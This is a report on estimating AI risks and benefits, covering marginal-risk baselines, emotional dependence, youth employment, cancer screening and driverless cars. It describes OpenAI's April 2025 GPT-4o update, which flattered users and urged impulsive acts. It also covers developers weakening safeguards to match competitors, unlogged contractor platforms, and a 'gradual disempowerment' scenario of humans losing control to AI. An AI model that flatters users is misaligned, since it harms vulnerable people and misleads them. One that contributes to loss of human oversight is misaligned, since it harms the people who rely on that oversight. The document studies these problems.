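A serious objection to marginal risk is that small increases can accumulate as the baseline moves. If each release adds $10 million a year in harm and each developer considers that acceptable, 20 releases add $200 million a year, although nobody approved an increase of more than $10 million. A percentage limit can be worse, because if each release may raise total harm by 5%, the total can double after about 14 releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to such exponential growth,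 and objects especially to developers who justify each open-weight release by comparing it with their last one.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. It also describes a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for the others. Of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator agreeing to relax an airline's safety rules because a competitor has caused more deaths.

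Developers reply that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model has none. In the framework that Williams and colleagues examined, OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards in that situation, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic now argues more broadly that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research.

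This argument about misuse is reasonable if criminals can easily switch models. Suppose a rival releases a model as capable as the one in the invented example, with no safeguards. If every group switches to it, the first developer's safeguards no longer prevent any harm. But if groups responsible for 40% of the harm don't know about the rival's model or can't run it, those safeguards still prevent 40% of $15 million, or $6 million a year. Criminals may also gain from combining two models with different strengths. Developers often know too little about a rival's model to judge its abilities or safeguards.

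The argument is much weaker for accidents, because a second chatbot that gives bad health advice reaches additional people. For loss of control, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

Even where the developers' argument succeeds, it shows only that one company can't do much alone, not that the total risk is acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they specify it and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Developers can also report both the total risk and the increase, and in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) praises Anthropic's August 2026 report for doing so. In the invented example, that would mean publishing the $105 million total next to the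 $10 million increase. Somebody with authority over all the developers would still have to act on the total, and Anthropic recommends in its own policy that third parties oversee all of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Harm can also come from a behaviour that nobody tested for. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

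OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of checks before the update's launch. Standard tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users, but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experts spent time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

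OpenAI's update did well on the standard tests and users liked it, but some experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the good results against the experts' impressions and decided to launch the update.

OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery that users enjoyed.

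Small trials are also bad at finding rare harms. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in a crisis where an overly agreeable answer could be dangerous. A trial with 20,000 people would include about two such users, and both might give the model a thumbs-up. Among 500 million users, there would be about 50,000 of them. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's statements don't include an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

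Two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could block a launch even when the ratings were good. It also promised to give more weight to experts' impressions, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its launch.

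### Checking estimates after release

Volunteer testing is one form of staged release, in which a developer starts with a few users and expands access only if the results are acceptable. The size of each stage determines what the developer can find. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, the chance of at least one case among 10,000 users is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 100,000 users, at least one case is almost certain. But the developer still has to recognise it, and some harms, such as emotional dependence, may take months to develop. Staged release is less informative about misuse, because criminals may not be among the first users or may wait until more people have access. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't return to an earlier stage of release.

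After release, developers can look for misuse in their own records. Anthropic (2026) reported on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. All but one involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more capable Fable and Mythos classes. That could mean that the safeguards on the more capable models work, that fewer criminals had access to those models, or that skilled criminals are harder to detect. Monitoring also misses whatever the developer doesn't record. On the contractor platforms with no bioweapon filters, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

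Public incident databases cover more companies, but their entries vary a great deal. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) has an AI-generated summary and concerns a company's report about risk, so anyone using such a database to count harms first has to separate actual harms from warnings. Companies may also disclose only some of their incidents. In a letter to Anthropic about the break-ins during testing, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully explained which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones.

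Under-reporting can hide the effect of a release completely. In the invented cyber example, the new model raises total harm from $101 million to $105 million a year. If victims report a quarter of their losses, recorded losses rise from about $25.3 million to $26.3 million. But if the model had no effect and victims reported 26% of their losses instead of 25%, the recorded increase would be about the same. Even with perfect reporting, investigators would struggle to determine which attacks had succeeded because of AI, and which AI the criminals had used.

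This may be why there are so few checks of risk estimates against later events. Anthropic corrected one estimate in August 2026, after it discovered the gap on its contractor platforms. The Next Web reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the earlier assessment had not considered those platforms. The company had used one of its models to search the human messages in 133 million exchanges. Excluding its own teams' work and deliberate red-teaming, the search flagged 62 conversations as high risk. Staff read all of them and found no clearly concerning misuse. The new rating therefore corrects a false assumption about safeguards but doesn't test whether the estimate predicted the right amount of harm.

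Researchers have checked some predictions about earlier steps on the pathway. For example, the forecasts for the 2025 laboratory trial were too high for novices both with and without AI. Security companies could help check SaferAI's prediction about ransom attacks in the same way, since they can observe attempts sooner and more directly than total losses.

*CENTRY* (2026) goes further and proposes updating risk estimates continually from a system's observed behaviour, on the grounds that risk changes with the conditions of deployment. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian networks can also take in new evidence from incidents, but they list validating risk models among the field's open problems. Company policies rarely require such updates. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta was the only developer that had committed to looking for new kinds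 of risk after release or adding them to its risk models.

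## From one deployed system to effects across society

The simplest way to estimate an effect on society is to multiply the effect on one user by the number of users. Suppose that a chatbot harms 1 in 100,000 of its users each week with bad medical advice, which is an invented rate. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the number OpenAI reported in September 2026, it harms:

1,200,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 12,000 people a week

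Multiplication works here because the advice one person gets doesn't depend on how many other people use the chatbot. The number of people harmed in a year is less certain. It is 624,000 if the chatbot harms different people every week, and far fewer if it keeps harming the same ones.

Many other effects, including benefits such as gains in health and security, depend on how many people use AI and on how everyone else responds.

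### Where multiplication fails

Errors do more damage when many organisations make them at once. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 hospitals use AI to plan their operations, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious breakdown. If the hospitals use different systems that fail independently, about 10 break down in a typical year, and neighbouring hospitals can take their patients. If they all use the same system and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still 10 a year, but all 1,000 break down together about once every 100 years. No hospital can then take another's patients, so each breakdown does more harm.

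*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity has been resilient so far because it has many parts that fail for unrelated reasons. AI may be reducing that variety. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found in 2025 that generative AI depends on a few suppliers.

Multiplication can also give a total that is too high, because a harm runs out of people to reach. If one AI-written scam fools 5% of a town of 100,000, it has 5,000 victims. Multiplying by 40 such scams gives 200,000 victims, twice the population. If each scam fools people independently, the number who fall for at least one is:

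100,000 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 87,000

Feedback makes an effect grow after the first users feel it. Suppose that 100 people stop confiding in their friends because a chatbot is easier to talk to. Their friends now have fewer people to confide in, so 50 of them do the same, then 25 more, and so on. If each round is *r* times the size of the one before, the total is:

total = first effect ÷ (1 − *r*)

The total is 200 people when *r* is 0.5, 1,000 when it is 0.9, and 2,000 when it is 0.95, so a small error in *r* can double the estimate. If *r* is 1 or more, the effect grows until something else stops it.

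People also adapt, which makes *r* negative. Suppose banks respond to voice-cloning fraud by adding checks that stop one attempt for every two that succeed. About 67 of every 100 attempts then succeed. A study of the fraud's first month would overestimate the later harm, while a first-month study in the chatbot example would underestimate it.

Finally, a calculation based on users leaves out AI's effects on people who don't use it. A graduate who has never used a chatbot may not find a first job because employers use AI, and AI's effects on energy, water and the climate reach non-users too. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that, in a survey of Danish workers, AI had created new tasks even for some people who had never used it.

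### A cascade traced link by link

Some of these effects begin inside a single product. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use the word "cascade" for the way the parts of an AI system act on each other until their effects add up. Their main illustration is a company's mental health chatbot:

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about project deadlines and working late.
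3. An outside AI service checks whether this is a mental health crisis, and its answer is yes.
4. That answer sends a crisis plan to the company's server.
5. A language model receives the plan and the background, and writes a therapeutic reply to a crisis.
6. The employee gets the reply, and the company now has a formal report of a high-priority case.

The employee may only have had a bad afternoon. A test of the language model would find nothing wrong, because the model responded to the plan it received. A test of the whole chatbot might show that it produces too many reports, but not why. The company, the outside service and the model's developer each see only their own part of the system.

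To illustrate how much the links can matter, suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 employees write messages like this each month and 100 of them are in a real crisis. When tested on single messages, the outside service recognises 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which is 495 people. With the work history attached, it wrongly flags 10%, or 990 people. The share of reports that concern a real crisis falls from 15% to 8%, although the service hasn't changed.

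Neumann and Singh's cascade ends with the report, but reports may also change how people behave. If employees hear about the reports and half stop writing to the chatbot, it will recognise about 45 real crises a month instead of 90.

The case is hypothetical, and Neumann and Singh don't estimate how common such cascades are. They recommend tracing how data changes as it passes from one component to the next. Tracing will be harder with AI agents, which can choose their tools while they work. It also covers only the links inside the system, so researchers need other methods for links that run through people.

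### What each method can identify

| Method | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | How common a behaviour is among a product's users | No view of non-users or of what would have happened otherwise |
| Surveys | What people do, feel and believe, including non-users | People may not know what caused their situation |
| Controlled trials | The average effect of what the researchers assign at random | Too small for rare harms and too short for slow ones |
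| Natural experiments | The effect of a change that reached some people and not others | The two groups might have drifted apart anyway |
| Simulation | What follows from a set of assumptions | The assumptions may be wrong |
| Scenarios | A possible chain of events and the links it needs | No measure of how likely the chain is |

A trial can also miss effects that appear only when many people use a system. If researchers give 500 job applicants an AI that improves their letters, they may get more interviews. If every applicant has the AI, employers may stop reading letters, and then no applicant would benefit from it.

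Simulation is most useful where an experiment would be unethical. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), for example, uses real cases to model how chatbots might contribute to harms such as addiction, psychosis and suicide. Such a simulation can suggest which chatbot behaviours to test for, but it can't show how many people those behaviours harm.

### Emotional dependence and mental health

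Some of the first signs that people were becoming attached to ChatGPT appeared in public posts on Reddit. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts made on the forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to sort the posts into topics, then looked for dates when a topic's share of posts began to rise or fall. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it both began to rise when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. However, the method allowed turning points only on the dates of major releases, so the match with GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it looks. Dai and colleagues make no formal claim that the model caused the rise.

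They also tested whether anyone could have noticed at the time. Their monitoring method processes posts as they arrive and raises an alert when a topic has grown by more than chance would explain. It would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, well before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but only if someone had already chosen therapy as a topic to watch. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time. A version of the method trained only on the earliest posts never raised an alert about therapy.

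More posts about therapy don't necessarily mean more harm. A fifth of the posts about therapy alone described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. People also post about what seems new or upsetting, and Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the public.

Forum posts are better at showing how much something matters to the people who write them. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which had a colder manner. Over the next week, users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the change, and at least 30.5% of these involved therapy, companionship or a sense of loss. By contrast, an analysis of ChatGPT's usage data had found that only about 2% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. The two percentages measure different things, since people who have lost a companion have more reason to post than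 those who used the model to check spelling. But they show that a rare use can be very important to the people who depend on it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found posts from people who called themselves addicted and described withdrawal and relapse.

#### How common is not how harmful

Only the companies can measure how common such attachment is among all their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of users each week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If the share of users is still 0.15% among 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week.

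This is an estimate of prevalence, the number of people in a certain state. It doesn't show how many are in that state because of the chatbot, or how many are worse off. That requires a baseline, here the rate at which the same people would have had the problem without the chatbot.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million people use a chatbot heavily and 200,000 of them (2%) become depressed within a year. If 1.5% would have become depressed without the chatbot, it caused 50,000 extra cases, but if 2.5% would have, it prevented 50,000. The company's data would show 200,000 depressed users in either case.

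Counting users at risk as users harmed can make incident counts meaningless. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, its method found 2 such cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 range comes from 12 matching entries, and nearly all of it depends on a few that each cover many people. One of these is based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, but a user who shows such signs may have received a good answer.

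*A pragmatic classification framework* also searched the OECD's incident monitor and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Part of the increase may reflect greater press interest after several widely reported suicides.

#### Looking for the cause

A study of Replika, a companion chatbot, comes closer to measuring an effect. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, researchers compared what nearly 2,000 active Reddit users wrote in the year before and the year after they first mentioned using an AI companion. They compared these changes with those of similar people. Replika users wrote more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups.

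This design controls for stable differences between people, such as a lifelong tendency to be lonely, but it can't fully account for changes that happen just as someone starts using the app. A person whose marriage has just ended may install a companion chatbot and become depressed, and the divorce could explain both. The language of posts is also a rough substitute for a diagnosis.

Random assignment solves the problem of events such as a divorce by making them equally likely in both groups. In March 2025, Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported on two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations. The other, by Fang and colleagues, was a trial that assigned nearly 1,000 people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants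 chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can show whether one version is worse than another but not whether people would be better off without one.

Trials can still show clearly how a chatbot should behave. In an experiment cited by Dai and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the AI. A developer can use this finding to reduce sycophancy in its chatbot without knowing how many of its users are lonely.

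A trial with 1,000 people is too small to reveal rare harms, as was OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on mental health as early, with small samples and no long-term studies. It notes that researchers have found both harm and possible therapeutic uses.

Developers can monitor AI systems for risky behaviour while better evidence is missing. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes detecting specific AI behaviours that could lead to psychological harm and tracking how they build up over a conversation. It warns that a single detection is not evidence that anyone was harmed. Researchers would have to follow the users as well as the conversations to find out whether the behaviours predict harm.

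### Jobs and pay

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore well below where it would be if it had kept pace:

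1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers have no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of job losses across the whole economy. The change has affected the number of jobs rather than base pay.

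The 19% is a gap between exposed and other occupations, not the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. Suppose exposed occupations and other occupations each employ 100 young people, and five move from the first group to the second. The gap is then 1 − (95 ÷ 105), or about 10%, although everybody still has a job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the gap as an estimate of AI's effect. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, it is smaller in national surveys, and exposed occupations were already following a somewhat different trend before ChatGPT's release. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Both facts are easier to explain if AI is part of the cause.

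Other data show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, mostly because of fewer hires. Changes in monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that firms using AI intensively had about the same total employment as others.

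#### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring what AI could do instead of what people use it for. In March 2026, Anthropic compared the two and found that AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but its records of how people use Claude covered only 33%. The tasks AI could in theory speed up also included authorising drug refills, which Anthropic had never seen Claude do. A study based on what AI could do may therefore treat an occupation as transformed when little has changed. Anthropic's records, however, understate AI use because they leave out what people do with other companies' models.

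Humlum and Vestergaard used a survey instead of either measure. It covered 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, and they linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours had changed since ChatGPT appeared for workers who used chatbots and workers who didn't. By December 2024, any average effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut it more than other firms.

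This is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause, at least up to 2024. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should be largest where people used them. But AI may also affect firms that don't use it. Suppose adopters hire 10% fewer beginners because of AI, and other firms also hire 10% fewer because they expect to adopt it soon. The study would then find no effect, even though AI had reduced hiring at both. The Danish data also end two years ago, and AI models have become much more capable since.

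Studies also reach different conclusions because they look at different outcomes. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, even after including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Anthropic also found no clear rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, although its method would probably miss a rise of less than about one percentage point. But it estimated that young people had become 14% less likely to start a job in those occupations, a result that is barely statistically significant.

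These findings are compatible because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a job in a shop or return to university, and neither counts as unemployment. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, rather than to layoffs.

When firms advertise fewer jobs because of AI, the effect is hard to detect by asking workers. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. Someone who loses a job may know why, but an applicant can't know that a firm would have advertised another post without AI.

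Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* reports that employment was about 4% higher, and output about 7% higher, in American local industries where exposure to AI rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation). AI can increase employment if cheaper work attracts enough new customers, and total employment can grow even while openings for beginners decline. Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily. The decline was steepest for low-paid service workers, and top earners had none. Something other than AI may be responsible, because Anthropic found that the workers most exposed to AI earn 47% more than those with no exposure. One possibility is the end of the rapid pay rises that low-paid Americans received after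 the pandemic.

The studies make it fairly certain that hiring of young people has slowed in occupations exposed to AI, but how much AI contributed is still unclear. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites Bank of Korea figures that are easy to overinterpret. Between June 2022 and June 2026, employment of Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure to AI. But the number of young Koreans is also shrinking, and most young workers may have been in exposed industries to begin with.

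### Gradual disempowerment

Harm to society might also build up even if every AI system does what its users want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government this way, without any AI trying to seize power. A test of one system couldn't show this, because the harm comes from AI replacing people almost everywhere.

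Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and most customers have money because they work. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, other governments could also become less dependent on their citizens and less responsive to them.

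Culture has a similar limit. The review *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive to last. If AI systems could sustain ideas that harm people, those ideas could spread further.

Competition would drive the change. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that lets a faster AI decide, and a country that keeps human officers may fear a rival that doesn't. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly describes a loss of control that builds up from many separate decisions to delegate, each of which can be reasonable.

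Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another moves the problem elsewhere. For example, if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, this could protect people's income but weaken their political power, because citizens who live on state payments have less influence over the state than citizens whose taxes pay for it. Companies that grow rich from AI could also use their money to influence the government that is supposed to restrain them.

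People could stay wealthy while deciding less and less, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer secure necessities such as food and land because AI-run businesses would outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived it.

#### The main objections

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, meaning that every *r* above is positive. Real societies also produce strikes, new political parties, bans and panics, and Jedlička finds it implausible that people would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects major social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, which could stop or redirect the process.

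Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to weaken, because strikes and protests have little force when AI can do the work, predict the protests and give machines the ability to police them. They and Jedlička therefore disagree largely about whether people will react while their work and cooperation still give them power. People have often resisted new technologies, which supports Jedlička, but in all those cases employers and governments still needed the people resisting.

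Another objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers could ask how to avoid losing control, and then follow the advice. This would help with mistakes people make because they don't foresee the consequences. It would help less if the advice were to reform the government or to slow down jointly with a rival, since others would also have to agree.

Nor does depending on AI always mean losing power. People depend on electricity without being ruled by it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two questions that are easy to confuse: how much influence people have at a given time, and whether they could ever get it back. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that people's influence becomes very low, and a 20% chance that such a loss would be permanent:

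0.30 × 0.20 = 6%

Someone who shares Jedlička's view might accept the 30% and put the second figure at 2%, which gives 0.6%. Someone persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues might put the second figure at 80%, which gives 24%. Nobody can tell from the available data which estimate is more accurate.

Evidence could still bear on the earlier steps. A long fall in labour's share of income would support the economic part of the argument, as would governments coming to rely on taxes from AI companies. Current job figures don't show such a change, since total employment in the payroll data grew. Growth in national income would not be reassuring, because people could become relatively disempowered even while the economy boomed. On a smaller scale, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI. It suggests a link to the larger scenario: teams of people and AI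 could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the scenario as a risk pathway in which AI becomes capable, companies adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and in the end they can't afford what they need to live. Developers can test only the first step before release. Most of the prevention would have to come later, through how societies adopt AI and whether they continue to meet people's needs.

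## Measuring benefits and avoided harms

If an assessment counted only harms, withholding an AI system would always look like the best choice, because an unused system harms nobody. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo that followed a meeting of experts, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that assessors should also consider the benefits people lose when a developer holds a system back. They expect estimating these benefits to be even harder than estimating risk. Benefits are often spread thinly over many people, and it is hard to predict how much one system will contribute to, say, a cure for cancer.

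A claimed benefit needs the same kinds of evidence as a claimed harm. The evidence has to show that the AI can do the task, that people do better with it in practice, that their lives change as a result, and that the change wouldn't have happened anyway. A capable AI may not help people in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors' patients would therefore hardly have benefited from GPT-4's ability.

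### Calculating avoided harm

Many of AI's benefits are harms that don't happen. Assessors can calculate them by subtraction:

avoided harm = baseline harm − harm with AI

Both terms have to cover the same kind of harm, the same population and the same period. The invented dosing app avoids 3,000 − 2,400 = 600 wrong doses a week if patients had no such app before. If they already had the better rival app, the result is −1,900, which means the app adds 1,900 wrong doses a week. Avoided harm is marginal risk with the sign reversed, so the choice of baseline matters just as much.

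The 600 is also a net figure. The app might prevent 1,000 wrong doses and cause 400 new ones, mostly in different patients. An assessor who lists the 600 as a benefit and the 400 as a harm subtracts the 400 twice. Reporting the 1,000 and the 400 separately avoids this and shows that some patients are worse off.

### A trial of breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence of a benefit from AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who were randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read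 the high-risk ones. Because the assignment was random, the standard group is a reliable baseline.

Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, a statistically significant difference. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% of women with AI and 1.4% without. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

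The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after screening has missed them or before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse than standard screening, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on a press release, presents the 12% as an established reduction.

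| Step towards a benefit | Result with AI and without | What the trial establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists find more cancers | 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women | A real increase |
| Radiologists have less to read | 44% less with AI | A real saving of work |
| Fewer cancers appear later | 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women | Probably no large increase, possibly a reduction |
| Fewer women die of breast cancer | Not measured | Nothing yet |

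Behind these rates, radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening and 82 appeared later, compared with 262 and 93 in the standard group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, or 65 more overall. Two random groups of almost equal size should include about the same number of women with cancer. Some of the gap may be chance, and some women in the standard group may have cancers that will appear only after the two years of follow-up. The rest may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have made the woman ill but whose treatment does harm.

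*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets finding the extra cancers as a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, but a small cancer might never have caused harm. In the extreme case that all 65 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, radiologists with AI would have found 273 of 355 harmful cancers, or 77%, and their advantage over standard screening would fall by more than half.

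### From cancers found to deaths avoided

Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three published analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, so researchers have to estimate deaths with simulations. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, simulated the British screening programme with accuracy figures from another Swedish trial, which used a different AI system. In the simulation, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI reduced breast cancer deaths from 1,545 to 1,506 per 100,000 women invited. The average gain was less than two hours of healthy life per woman, although a few women gained years.

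The simulation assigns each woman a stage of cancer and a survival time from English records, so the 39 avoided deaths follow from its assumptions about early detection. Other assumptions can reverse the result. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, an earlier British simulation found that AI saved money but slightly worsened health, because it assumed that AI would reduce the number of cancers found. Even without data on deaths, the Swedish trial gives good reason to reject that assumption for the system it tested.

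The 44% reduction in work is well established, but it improves health only if radiologists spend the time saved on other patients. That could matter a great deal in Britain, where there are 29% fewer consultant radiologists than needed, according to Hill and Roadevin. If a hospital cuts staff instead, it saves money but doesn't improve health.

All of these results are for one specialised AI system, which its developers had trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations. The trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The developer of a general-purpose model can't claim the same benefit for that model without a separate trial. Restricting chatbots also wouldn't remove the benefit of the specialised system.

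Using AI can also change the baseline against which its benefit is measured. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI did cause it, and doctors using AI found growths in, hypothetically, 35% of patients, switching the AI off for a week would suggest a benefit of 12.6 percentage points, although the gain since before adoption would be only 6.6.

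### Driverless cars and their human baseline

Nobody can easily assign a city's journeys at random to people and machines, so researchers who study driverless cars have to construct a baseline. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers at 3.77:

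(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 ≈ 841 injury crashes avoided

That is an 82% reduction. Counting per mile is essential because the fleet is growing, so the number of crashes can rise while the rate falls.

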